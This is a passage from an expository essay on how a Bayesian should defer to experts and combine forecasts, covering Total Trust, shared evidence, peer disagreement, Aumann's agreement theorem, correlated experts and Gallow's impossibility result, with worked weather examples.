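Conditional deference avoids this contradiction. The receiver adopts the opinion that the expert would have on learning who the expert was, a rule that philosophers call New Reflection. Dorst and colleagues object that it permits deference to someone whose unaided opinion on a question always points the wrong way. Suppose that whichever of Ann and Ben is the better judge gives a probability of 0.8 to its being the other. On learning the truth, both the better judge and the receiver would be certain of it, so the receiver satisfies New Reflection. But if she let the better judge place an even-money bet of £1 for her on which of them it was, she would be sure to lose, because the judge would bet on the other person.

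Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring, for any decision, to use the expert's probabilities instead of one's own. They compare this to granting a power of attorney. The receiver should grant it to the better judge in the first version of the story and withhold it in the second.

The earlier test, that her prior should equal the report she expects, gives the wrong result in both versions. In the first, her probability that Ann is the better judge is 0.5, but she expects the better judge to report 0.55, the average of 0.9 and 0.2, so she fails the test. In the second, she expects a report of exactly 0.5, so she passes.

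A weaker relative of adoption comes close to this kind of deference. If a receiver learns that the expert's probability for A is at least t, her own should be at least t:

P(A | the expert's probability for A is at least t) ≥ t

This condition, called Simple Trust, leaves room for modest experts, because a receiver who learns that the expert is at least 0.9 sure of something may reasonably become even surer of it. But neither Simple Trust nor a version that also covers conditional probabilities is quite strong enough. In one counterexample, a receiver gives three possibilities credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and a bet would win her 29 in the first, lose her 3 in the second and lose her 13 in the third. She meets both conditions. The expert might hold any of three sets of opinions and would expect a profit under each, so the expert would certainly take the bet. By her own credences, however,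 the receiver expects to lose 0.26.

Dorst and colleagues repair the condition by extending it from probabilities to estimates of any quantity, such as the winnings from a bet. They call the result Total Trust and prove that a receiver satisfies it exactly when she would let the expert make any decision for her. She also satisfies it exactly when she expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as her own on any reasonable measure.

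Van Fraassen defended Reflection by arguing that anyone who violates it will accept bets at different times that together guarantee a loss. Dorst and colleagues show that bets on fixed terms can't guarantee a loss for a person who totally trusts her future opinions, even if she violates Reflection. Bets whose price depends on her later opinions still can, though Dorst and colleagues doubt that losing them would make her irrational.

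Total Trust and Reflection coincide when the expert is certain of being the expert and the receiver defers on every question. They can differ if the receiver defers only about the weather. The essay *local trust* describes a forecaster, Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75 per cent, but you would still do better to let her make your decisions than to decide without her.

Suppose a receiver thinks a forecaster says 0.25 on half of all days, 0.75 on a quarter and 0.95 on a quarter, and that it rains on 20, 70 and 98 per cent of those days respectively. Her prior probability of rain is therefore 0.52. Someone offers her a ticket for £72 that pays £100 if it rains. On her own, she would refuse it. If she let the forecaster decide, he would buy it whenever he said 0.75 or 0.95, and she would expect to gain £6. She would never expect to do worse on any bet on rain by letting him decide.

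But if he tells her his number before she has to choose, she can do better than follow it. When he says 0.75, she should set her own probability at 0.70 and refuse the ticket. This avoids an expected loss of £2 and raises her expected gain over all days to £6.50. Total Trust shows when she should let him decide without first hearing his number. Once she has heard it, Total Trust alone is not enough reason to adopt it as her own.

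## Evidence the expert and the receiver share

Suppose the receiver sees the barometer fall and raises her credence in rain. The forecaster, who has read the same barometer, then tells her his probability of rain is 0.67. If she treats his whole number as new evidence, she counts the barometer twice. The yes-man who repeated her own 0.8 back to her was an extreme case, because he based his number only on her opinion.

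If the expert knew everything the receiver knew, the receiver might simply adopt his probability. More often, each has some evidence the other lacks, and they share the rest. The receiver wants to add the expert's private evidence to her own without counting the shared evidence twice.

### Dividing out the common starting point

The calculation is easy if both people start from the same credence, c, and each then sees some private evidence. Assume that the two pieces of private evidence are independent given rain and independent given a dry day. Let L₁ be the likelihood ratio of her evidence and L₂ that of his. Conditioning gives

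her odds = odds of c × L₁

his odds = odds of c × L₂

Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would have odds equal to the odds of c × L₁ × L₂. If she multiplies her odds by his, the odds of c come in twice, so she has to divide by them once:

combined odds = (her odds × his odds) / odds of c

The receiver doesn't need to know what the expert saw. Any evidence that would move his probability from c to q has the same likelihood ratio, the odds of q divided by the odds of c, so his report of q has that likelihood ratio too.

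In a desert town where it rains on one day in ten, c is 0.1, or odds of 1/9. Suppose she and the forecaster have both reached 0.3, or odds of 3/7, so each has seen evidence that multiplied the odds of rain by almost four. The combined odds are (3/7 × 3/7) / (1/9), or about 1.65, which is a credence of 0.62. If she forgot to divide by 1/9, she would get odds of 9/49, or a credence of 0.16. Learning that he too had seen signs of rain would then make her less confident of it, because she would have counted the town's dryness twice.

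The answer depends heavily on where the two people started. In every row of this table, both of them are now at 0.3.

| Common starting credence | What each person's private evidence favours | Combined credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rain | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | Neither | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | A dry day | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | A dry day, more strongly | 0.07 |

Multiplying without dividing is right only in the third row, because a credence of 0.5 has odds of 1.

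Easwaran and colleagues apply this correction to friends in Southern California who are planning a day at the beach. They all know that it is sunny there on 80 per cent of days. If two of them say 0.8, neither has learned anything about the day in question, but multiplying their odds would give a probability of 0.94. Dividing the product by the odds of 0.8 brings the probability back to 0.8. The same correction works for people who pool what they know, agree on a credence and then gather separate evidence. In that case c is the credence they agreed on, which is the one their shared evidence supports and need not be anyone's original prior.

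This makes a large difference in the desert town. Suppose both people have read the barometer, which supports a credence of 0.25, and each has then seen a small private sign that raised their credence to 0.3. She should now divide by the odds of 0.25, which gives her 0.36 instead of 0.62.

The formula also depends on the private evidence being independent given the weather, which may not be true of real forecasts. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, point out that forecasters study features of the atmosphere, such as humidity and radar signatures, which only partly predict rain. Suppose the air over the town is unsettled on one day in seven, and that it rains on 70 per cent of unsettled days and never on the others, so the base rate is still 0.1. If two people each give rain a probability of 0.3, and their evidence is independent given the state of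 the air, their combined credence should be 0.77 that the air is unsettled and therefore 0.54 that it will rain. Evidence about the air could never raise their credence in rain above 0.7, but the formula can give a higher probability.

### When the receiver doesn't know what they share

You can't tell from two forecasts alone how much evidence the forecasters share. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) illustrates this with two forecasters who have each seen a coin flip. The right combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different ones, even though their forecasts are identical in the two cases. These would be the probabilities that the coin is two-headed if someone had picked it at random from a fair coin and a two-headed one, and each forecaster had seen it land heads once.

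A receiver who is unsure about the overlap can include her uncertainty in the likelihoods. The online essay *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a review of a 1982 paper with the same title, has an example. A coin favours one side, landing on it 90 per cent of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone tosses the coin twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the tosses, chosen at random, and neither knows which toss the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 0.9 confident that the coin favours heads.

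Benjamin then tells Abigail that his credence is 0.9. If he saw the same toss as she did, he was certain to say this. If he saw the other toss, he would say it with probability 0.9 if the coin favours heads and 0.1 if it favours tails. Averaging over the two possibilities, she gets likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.55. Their ratio is 1.73, which raises her credence to 0.94. If they then tell each other which toss they saw, her credence will rise to 0.99 if the tosses were different or return to 0.90 if they were the same.

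She can't solve the problem by choosing better weights for the two forecasts. According to *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017), any weight on a forecast applies equally to its shared and private parts. In the barometer example, averaging the two log-odds correctly counts the shared evidence once, but gives each private sign only half its proper weight. Adding the log-odds counts the private signs in full, but counts the shared evidence twice.

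A listener who hears two forecasters but doesn't know their common prior has to guess it. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) proposes using the average of their forecasts as the guess. In the desert town, that guess would be 0.3, and the listener would stay at 0.3 when the right answer was 0.62. Still, Chen and colleagues report that, if the forecasters' evidence is independent given the outcome, the listener's expected Brier penalty under this method is at most 0.026 higher than if the listener knew everything about the forecasters' situation. If the listener knows nothing about how the forecasters' evidence is related, no rule has a better worst case than ignoring both forecasts and always saying 0.5.

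### Two readings of the same evidence

Suppose that the receiver and the forecaster have studied the same charts, and that the receiver gives rain a probability of 0.8 while the forecaster gives it 0.2. His report can change her probability only by making her doubt her own reading of the charts, as with any peer who has the same evidence. If she were certain that she had read them correctly, his report would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

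Suppose the charts, properly read, support a probability of rain of either 0.8 or 0.2, and she thought these equally likely before she looked. Suppose also that she and the forecaster each misread charts one time in ten. She reads the charts as supporting 0.8, so her odds that they do are 9 to 1. The forecaster then reports 0.2, which he is nine times as likely to do if the charts support 0.2, so her odds return to even. Her credence in rain should therefore be 0.5, midway between 0.8 and 0.2.

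Adam Elga defends this answer, which philosophers call the equal weight view. In terms of likelihoods, Elga claims that a disagreement like this is just as probable if she made the mistake as if he did, provided she considered him an equally good judge beforehand. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, quotes Elga's main argument. Suppose that whenever they disagreed, she could be 70 per cent confident that the mistake was his. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about seventy and would conclude that she was the better judge. Elga considers it absurd that she could reach this conclusion without checking a single outcome.

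Kelly replies that the likelihoods should take account of the charts. Someone who knew only that one competent person had said 0.8 and another 0.2 should be at 0.5, but the receiver can also see the charts. If they clearly support 0.8 and she can see why, this disagreement may be much more probable if he made the mistake than if she did. With a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 1, for example, her credence in rain would be 0.68. Kelly gives no formula, but holds that in a case like this she should end up between 0.5 and the credence that the charts support. Elga's argument doesn't apply to this view, because it doesn't tell her to be 70 per cent confident in every dispute and sometimes requires her to conclude that the mistake was hers.

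Kelly has two further objections to equal weight. Suppose the charts support only 0.3, but one person misreads them as supporting 0.7 and the other 0.9. Splitting the difference would make 0.8 the reasonable credence for both, although neither had any good reason to go above 0.3. Kelly also compares other people's judgments to litmus paper, which is evidence only because it is a reliable sign of something else. The charts are evidence for the same reason, so it would be strange if only the judgments counted.

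Ignoring the other person would also be wrong. Kelly imagines a mathematician who has found a valid proof, but whose colleagues all independently declare it unsound. She should lose some confidence, even though they are mistaken. In 2005 Kelly had been sceptical of this, partly because of an argument about double counting: if she already has all her colleagues' evidence, their opinions seem to add nothing. Kelly abandons that position in the later paper. Their opinions are evidence about whether she has weighed the rest of her evidence correctly, and she hasn't counted that yet.

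Kelly's view has a practical drawback, because a person who has misread the charts will usually also think she can see why they support her reading. Kelly accepts that misreading the charts can feel the same as reading them correctly, but denies that the two readers are equally reasonable. Kelly may be right about that, but it gives the receiver little help in finding out which reader she is. Elga's rule is easier for her to follow because it relies on what she thought of the forecaster before the dispute.

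The two views often agree in practice. If one spectator at a close horse race gives a probability of 0.8 that a particular horse won and another gives 0.2, both should move to 0.5. Kelly points out that they have different evidence, because each has only their own view of the finish. The common-prior formula gives the same answer if both started at 0.5.

Two people's credences can be given equal weight without being averaged. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, describe two people with different credences about propositions p and q. If they average their credences and then learn that p is true, both give q a probability of 0.59. If they learn p first and then average, they give it 0.51. The order shouldn't matter, since they have the same information either way. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that equal weight should require only that the result stay the same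 if the two people swap credences, which is also true of multiplying.

### Exchanging probabilities until they agree

After hearing the forecaster's probability, the receiver can reply with her own updated probability, and he can then revise his. The mathematical work on such exchanges begins with Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which proves that if two people have the same prior, and their current credences in A are common knowledge, those credences must be equal, however much their evidence differs. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

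To prove this, let K be everything that is common knowledge between them. K divides into separate cases according to what she might have learned. Her credence in A is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, q₁, in every case. The probability of A given K is an average over these cases, so it is also q₁. In the same way, dividing K according to what he might have learned shows that the probability of A given K is his credence, q₂. Since they share a prior, these are the same probability, so q₁ = q₂.

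The receiver and the forecaster can know each other's probabilities and still disagree, as an example adapted from Aumann shows. Four weather patterns are equally probable, and it rains under patterns 1 and 4. The receiver can tell only whether the pattern is one of the first two or one of the last two. The forecaster can tell only whether it is pattern 4. Today it is pattern 1, so the receiver gives rain a probability of 1/2 and the forecaster gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. But the forecaster can't be sure that the receiver knows his, because he hasn't ruled out pattern 3, under which she would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

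Suppose they now state their credences in turn.

| Statement | What the other person learns | Her credence | His credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She says 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say this under any pattern | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| He says 1/3 | It isn't pattern 4, which she already knew | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| She says 1/2 again | It isn't pattern 3, or she would now have said 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| He says 1/2 | Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |

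The expert says 1/2 both times, but her answer changes the receiver's probability of rain only the second time. By then he is certain that she will say 1/2 if it is going to rain, and thinks there is a 1/2 chance that she will say it if the day will be dry. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, which raises his odds of rain from 1/2 to 1.

John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that an exchange like this must end in agreement after a finite number of steps if there are finitely many possible states of the world. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they recall that two people can repeat different numbers for any chosen number of rounds before they suddenly agree. They also construct a case in which each person says 1/4 twice and then both jump to 3/4. Any finite series of numbers could be the start of a rational exchange, except that if one person says 0 or 1, the other must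 agree at once.

An expert and a receiver can agree without having shared all their evidence. *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each roll a fair die in private and want to know whether the two results match. Whatever they rolled, both put the probability of a match at 1/6, so they agree, and neither learns anything from the other's answer. If Alice told Bob her roll, he would know whether the dice matched.

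Aumann gives an example in which two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally probable. One sees a single toss land heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 probability of heads. The other sees a single toss land tails and gives it 1/3. When they tell each other their probabilities, both move to 1/2. In examples like this, nobody has to assess how good the other person's judgment is. Each knows what the other might have seen and what probability they would give in each case, so the likelihoods follow from the common prior. Outside such models, the receiver has to work out the likelihoods some other way.

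But suppose she has seen three heads and one tail, which also puts her at 2/3, and doesn't know how many tosses he has seen. Learning that his credence is 1/3 should move her to 0.57 if he saw one toss, 0.50 if he saw four and 0.46 if he saw seven. So she needs an opinion about how much evidence he has before she can update on his number. Aumann's theorem still implies that they will eventually agree by exchanging credences repeatedly, but only if they started with the same opinion about how many tosses each was likely to see.

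### When the starting points differ

None of this guarantees agreement between people with different priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that such differences have no rational basis, and that people who have always had the same information should have the same probabilities. Aumann notes that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because each may suspect the other of some systematic bias.

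Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one with a credence of 0.7 and the other with a slightly lower one, who each regard the other's credence as reasonable. It is hard to see why either should change their credence. A defender of the equal weight view can reply that such a case is impossible because any body of evidence supports exactly one credence. In Bayesian terms, this means only one prior is rational, a view that few Bayesians hold and de Finetti rejected.

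People with different priors can still learn from each other. In the desert town, suppose the receiver started at 0.1 as before, but the forecaster has just arrived from somewhere wetter and started at 0.3. Each then sees private evidence with the same likelihood ratio of almost four, which takes the receiver to 0.3 and the forecaster to 0.62. If the receiver knows the forecaster's prior, she can divide his current odds by his prior odds to recover the strength of his evidence, and she moves to 0.62. He does the same with her probability and moves to 0.86. They have now shared all the relevant evidence and know each other's credences, but they still disagree.

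If she wrongly assumed that he had also started at 0.1, she would move to 0.86 herself, because she would mistake his expectation of wet weather for evidence of rain. To avoid this, she has to judge which number from him would be neutral, like the midpoint in Lindley's model. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that the neutral number might be 0.6 instead of 0.5 for an over-optimistic basketball fan talking about his own team.

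## More than one expert

Suppose the receiver hears two forecasters, Ann and Ben, both say 0.67, a number she would adopt from either of them alone. The probability she should adopt after hearing both depends on whether they saw the same evidence, as it did with the two forecasters who had each seen a coin flip. She can't work that out from her separate opinions of Ann and Ben, however accurate they are.

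### The joint likelihood

With two reports, the Bayesian rule becomes

P(A | q₁, q₂) / P(not A | q₁, q₂) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(q₁, q₂ | A) / P(q₁, q₂ | not A)]

The receiver now needs a joint likelihood, which is her probability that Ann says q₁ and Ben says q₂ about the same day. She can split it into two judgments:

P(q₁, q₂ | A) = P(q₁ | A) × P(q₂ | q₁, A)

The last factor is her probability that Ben says q₂ before a wet day, given that Ann has said q₁. If Ann's report doesn't change this probability, and the same holds for dry days, the two reports are independent given the weather, and she can multiply their separate likelihood ratios. If Ben copies Ann, the factor is 1 whether the day is wet or dry.

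The number of judgments she must make grows quickly with the number of forecasters. For one forecaster who only says 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, she needs two probabilities for wet days and two for dry ones, since the third follows in each case. Two such forecasters can give nine pairs of reports, so she needs sixteen probabilities. For ten forecasters she needs 118,096, or only 40 if their reports are independent given the weather. This reduction makes independence an appealing assumption, and Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, notes that most mathematical methods for combining experts make it.

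### DeGroot's two experts

DeGroot gives an example where this assumption fails badly. Each of two experts always says either 1/4 or 3/4. Both say 1/4 with probability 1/16, both say 3/4 with probability 9/16, and each of the two possible disagreements has probability 3/16. The event happens exactly when they agree.

The receiver would adopt either expert's probability after hearing it alone. Ann says 1/4 with probability 1/16 + 3/16, and the event happens only in the first of those cases, so its probability given her report is (1/16)/(4/16), or 1/4. When she says 3/4, the probability is (9/16)/(12/16), or 3/4. The same holds for Ben. But someone who hears both reports knows for certain whether the event will happen.

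DeGroot gives only the numbers, but a card game would produce them. Ann and Ben each draw a card from their own pack, in which three quarters of the cards are red, and the event is that the colours match. If Ann draws red, she gives a match a probability of 3/4, the chance that Ben drew red too. If she draws black, she gives it 1/4. Ben reasons the same way, so the receiver can infer both cards from the two probabilities and knows whether the colours match.

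Her prior for the event is 10/16. The table compares the right answers with those she would get by averaging the reports or by multiplying the likelihood ratios she has for each expert separately (1/5 for a report of 1/4, and 9/5 for a report of 3/4).

| Reports | Average | Separate ratios multiplied | Correct credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 |
| One says each | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0 |
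| Both say 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1 |

The first row would be different for other pairs of experts with the same individual habits. After two reports of 1/4, the correct credence would be 0.25 if Ben copied Ann, but 0.06 if their reports were independent given the event.

Calling Ann and Ben "independent experts" would not help. Their reports are independent overall, since 1/4 × 1/4 is 1/16, but they are far from independent given that the event happens, because then they always match. Multiplying likelihood ratios requires independence conditional on the event.

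The example also shows a limit on what the receiver can learn from refinement, which depends on each expert's reports taken alone. DeGroot points out that even if Ann is more refined than Ben, Ben's report may still be worth having after Ann's.

### Correlated experts

Forecasters rarely have complementary information like this. Their opinions are usually similar, and the receiver has to decide how much a second one adds. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a model that allows for dependence between experts and is fairly easy to use with normal distributions. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995), in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions*, report that French investigated the normal model for probabilities at length in 1980 and 1981, and list Lindley among those who model experts' joint opinions in a Bayesian way.

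In the one-expert version, the expert's log-odds vary around one average before wet days and another before dry days. Suppose now that there are n experts with the same averages, m₁ and m₂, and the same variance, v. Suppose also that any two of them have a correlation of r among wet days, and the same correlation among dry days. Then the receiver needs only the mean of their log-odds, x̄. Its variance is

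v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

because the mean combines n variances of v with n(n − 1) covariances of rv, all divided by n². Putting this in place of v in the one-expert formula gives

new log-odds = prior log-odds + [n / (1 + (n − 1)r)] × [(m₁ − m₂)/v] × [x̄ − (m₁ + m₂)/2]

The only change is the first bracket, which is the number of independent experts who would be as informative as these n. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit this expression to Clemen and Winkler (1985). In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler studied estimates of a quantity and asked how many independent experts would leave the same error variance.

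Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. The last column below assumes that ten forecasters all say 0.67, each like the moderately good one from before, whose 0.67 moved the receiver from 0.5 to 0.75.

| Correlation r | Two experts are worth | Ten are worth | Any number are worth at most | Her credence after ten say 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
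| 0 | 2 | 10 | no limit | 0.99999 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

The limit is 1/r, so a thousand experts with a correlation of 0.5 provide slightly less information than two independent ones. A small correlation matters a great deal in a large group. A receiver who ignores a correlation of 0.2 among ten experts will treat them as nearly three times as informative as they are.

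When the experts differ in skill, combining their forecasts can give stranger results. Suppose the receiver starts at 0.5 and would adopt either forecaster's probability if she heard only that one. Ann's log-odds average +2 before wet days and −2 before dry ones, with a standard deviation of 2. Ben's average +0.5 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. Their errors have a correlation of 0.8. In the normal model of Dawid and colleagues, the receiver's new log-odds should then be 1.67 times Ann's minus 1.67 times Ben's, so if both forecasters say 0.8, the two terms cancel and she should stay at 0.5.

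If tomorrow is dry, Ann's report is 1.7 standard deviations above her usual level for a dry day and Ben's is 1.9 above his. Those errors are large but similar, as expected from two people who tend to go wrong together. If tomorrow is wet, Ann is 0.3 below her usual level for a wet day and Ben is 0.9 above his. Those errors are smaller, but it is unusual for these two to err in opposite directions. The two explanations are equally probable. The receiver is using Ben's report mainly to detect the errors in Ann's, so if Ben had said 0.6 instead, she should have gone up to 0.84.

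### Judging the correlation

Experts give similar opinions partly because they read the same evidence. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Broomell and Budescu also cite studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

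Using different evidence may not make experts' opinions much less correlated. Broomell and Budescu model each expert's opinion as a weighted average of cues plus random error, and find that the correlation between the cues is especially important to how strongly the opinions correlate. Suppose one forecaster looks only at a barometer and another only at a hygrometer. Apart from random error, their opinions correlate exactly as strongly as the two readings do. If the readings have a correlation of 0.5, and each forecaster instead gives two thirds of the weight to their own instrument and one third to the other's, the correlation between their opinions rises to 0.93.

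The receiver should check what a published correlation measures before she uses it in the formula. The formula's r is the correlation among wet days alone or dry days alone, so it excludes the agreement that comes from both experts being right. Suppose half the days in a town are wet, and two forecasters are each as accurate as the moderately good one. Even if r is 0, their log-odds have a correlation of 0.44 over all days, because both tend to go up before rain. If she observes a correlation of 0.8 over all days, r is only 0.64, and ten such forecasters are worth 1.5 independent ones, rather than the 1.2 she would get by using 0.8 as r.

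If Ann and Ben have both forecast rain for years, someone using their forecasts can avoid estimating correlations by looking up the days when Ann said 0.7 and Ben said 0.4 and counting how many were wet. This method needs a lot of data. If both round to one decimal place, there are 121 possible pairs, so ten years of daily forecasts give about 30 days for each pair on average, and hardly any for the unusual ones. With a third forecaster, the average falls below three days per combination.

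Otherwise someone has to judge the correlation. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, tested several ways of getting people to judge correlations and found that asking for the correlation directly gave the most accurate and least variable answers. Training and familiarity with the variables each improved performance somewhat. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, found that averaging several people's answers improved accuracy more than averaging one person's answers from several methods. A correlation between two forecasters' errors is probably harder to judge than one between two familiar quantities, though, because the errors are harder to observe.

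The dependence between experts may also be weaker than the highest published figures suggest. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert judgments about quantities whose true values later became known. The accuracy of one expert's central estimate depended only modestly on the accuracy of another's, and whether one expert's 90 per cent range contained the truth depended much less on whether another's did. Agreement among the experts did not predict how well the panel performed, so a receiver shouldn't treat agreement as a sign of quality.

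### Adopting two experts at once

A receiver might be willing to adopt either Ann's or Ben's probability on hearing it alone, but she can't adopt both if they differ. Once the receiver has heard Ann's, Ben no longer has all of the receiver's information, so he no longer meets DeGroot's definition of an expert. Lindley, commenting on Dawid and colleagues, calls people like Ann and Ben "experts in isolation but not in sequence". He suggests telling Ben what Ann said and then adopting Ben's revised probability. Dawid and Mortera reply that this only leaves Ben with the problem of combining Ann's probability with his own.

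A compromise between the two numbers seems the obvious solution. Gallow (2018), in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proves that it is usually incoherent. No probability function can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The receiver isn't certain that Ann and Ben will give the same number.
- If she learns only that Ann says q₁, her credence in A will be q₁, whatever q₁ is.
- If she learns only that Ben says q₂, her credence in A will be q₂, whatever q₂ is.
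- If she learns both, her credence will be wq₁ + (1 − w)q₂, with a fixed weight w strictly between 0 and 1.

With finitely many possible reports, the proof needs only the ordinary laws of probability. With infinitely many, it also assumes that her probabilities add up over infinite lists of possibilities, and that her credence in A is always an average of her credences given each possible report.

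The proof is short. Suppose she has heard only Ann's q₁. Her credence is then the average of where she would end up after hearing Ben as well, which is wq₁ + (1 − w)E[q₂ | q₁]. The second condition makes this equal to q₁, so she must expect Ben's number to be q₁ on average. By the same reasoning, when she has heard only Ben's number, she must expect Ann's to equal it on average. It follows that E[q₁q₂] equals both E[q₁²] and E[q₂²], and therefore

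E[(q₁ − q₂)²] = E[q₁²] − 2E[q₁q₂] + E[q₂²] = 0

So she must be certain that they will agree, which contradicts the first condition.

The online essay *How to serve two epistemic masters* explains the result with extreme reports. Suppose neither forecaster ever goes below 0.2. When Ann says 0.2, Ben says at least 0.2. If he might say more, a compromise would sometimes take the receiver above 0.2 and never below it, so her credence on hearing Ann's 0.2 alone should already be above 0.2. She can adopt Ann's 0.2 only if Ben says 0.2 whenever Ann does. The same argument then applies to the next lowest number, and so on up the scale.

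The result doesn't require a fixed weight. In *How to serve two epistemic masters*, which shares its title with the essay, Wroński and Gyenis (2024) prove it for any rule that keeps the experts' number when they agree and gives a number strictly between theirs when they don't, provided there are finitely many possible reports.

Gallow's own example needs even less. A friend has seen both forecasts and remembers that each gave 1/3, but not whether each was for rain or for a dry day. Each forecaster's probability of rain is therefore 1/3 or 2/3. Suppose the receiver would adopt either forecaster's probability if she heard it alone, and would keep it if the other forecaster agreed. If Ann says 1/3 and Ben says 2/3, adopting Ann's number alone requires the probability of rain in this case to be 1/3, while adopting Ben's alone requires it to be 2/3. Whatever weights the receiver gives the two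 forecasts, she can avoid the contradiction only by giving this case a probability of zero.

Gallow thinks the mistake is probably the plan to adopt either forecaster's probability on hearing it alone. A receiver who intends to average the two forecasts equally could coherently move to 5/12 on hearing Ann's 1/3, because she thinks Ben might have said 2/3. She could instead rank the forecasters and ignore Ben whenever she has heard Ann.

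She can also keep both experts and give up compromising between them, as DeGroot's example shows. Wroński and Gyenis give a less extreme example, in which a parent wants to know whether a child's cookie contained peanut butter. One teacher remembers the cookie's colour and gives a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, and another remembers its shape and gives 0.3 or 0.7. The parent can coherently adopt either teacher's probability on hearing it alone, if hearing 0.6 and 0.7 together leads the parent to 0.78, and hearing 0.4 and 0.3 together leads to 0.22. When the teachers are both above 0.5 or both below it, the parent's probability is more extreme than either of theirs.

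Compromising between experts can do little harm in practice. In another of Wroński and Gyenis's examples, the experts disagree in only 4 per cent of cases, and never by more than 0.1. A receiver who averages them can adopt one expert's numbers exactly and come within 0.002 of the other's. Gallow's theorem rules out adopting both experts' numbers exactly, but it doesn't imply that an average of two similar forecasts will be far wrong.

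### Which formulas are coherent

Dawid and colleagues had already proved the main point in 1995. They assume that the receiver and the experts began with the same probabilities for everything relevant, and that each expert then learned something more. If Φ is the credence she would reach after hearing both reports, it must satisfy two conditions:

0 ≤ Φ ≤ 1

E[Φ | q₁] = q₁ and E[Φ | q₂] = q₂

These are also sufficient. Given a distribution for the reports, any formula that meets them is one that a coherent receiver could use.

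Dawid and colleagues prove that if the two experts' reports and the prior are combined in a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1, the three weights can't all be positive. If the prior has no weight and both experts have some, the experts must always agree, as Gallow concludes. A coherent formula usually gives the prior a negative weight, because both experts' probabilities already include it.

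The drawing pin shows how this works. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that every share of point-up landings is equally probable, which gives 0.5 for the next throw. Ann and Ben then each watch four different throws and see three land point up, so each says 2/3. In this case the correct formula is

Φ = 0.6q₁ + 0.6q₂ − 0.2 × 0.5

which gives 0.7. Someone who had watched all eight throws would also say 0.7. The receiver goes above 2/3 even though she would have adopted 2/3 from either of them. In all the formulas of this type that Dawid and colleagues examine, apart from special cases in which one expert adds nothing to the other, two identical reports leave her at the shared number only if it was her prior.

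Winkler, in the published discussion, objects that the receiver's scant prior information shouldn't matter when real experts are available. The pin example partly supports this objection. If Ann and Ben had each watched a thousand throws, their weights would be about 0.5 each and the prior's about −0.001, so a simple average would be almost exactly right. But their probabilities would then rarely differ by more than a few hundredths, and Gallow's theorem has little practical effect when experts agree that closely.

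The conditions still allow some surprising formulas. Suppose the receiver thinks that each forecaster's number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other's. Dawid and colleagues show that only one formula is then coherent. She must be certain of rain if the two numbers add up to more than 1, and certain of a dry day otherwise. If Ann says 0.6, for example, it will rain if Ben says more than 0.4. The receiver gives that a probability of 0.6, which matches Ann's number, as it should. Winkler calls results like this seemingly pathological. Dawid and Mortera answer that they are perhaps a little artificial, and arise when two pieces of evidence together settle a question that neither settles alone.

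Some opinions a receiver might hold about a pair of experts are incoherent whatever formula she uses. Suppose Ann says 0.3 exactly when Ben says 0.7, and 0.7 exactly when Ben says 0.3. The receiver can't coherently be willing to adopt both experts' probabilities, because the days when Ann says 0.3 would have to be wet both 30 per cent and 70 per cent of the time.

French objects mainly to the shared starting point. He thinks that forecasts are most worth combining when they come from different views of the world, such as Keynesian and monetarist economics, and that the theory excludes these cases. Dawid and Mortera reply that the receiver can first translate each report into the credence she would have after hearing it alone. Suppose she starts at 0.5, and would move to 0.75 after hearing only Ann's 0.67 and to 0.6 after hearing only Ben's report. The translated numbers meet the conditions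 for adoption even though the original ones don't. If the reports are independent given the weather, her odds after hearing both are 3 × 1.5, or 4.5, which is a credence of 0.82. If they aren't, she still has to judge how the two forecasters' errors are related.

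## Finding the likelihoods

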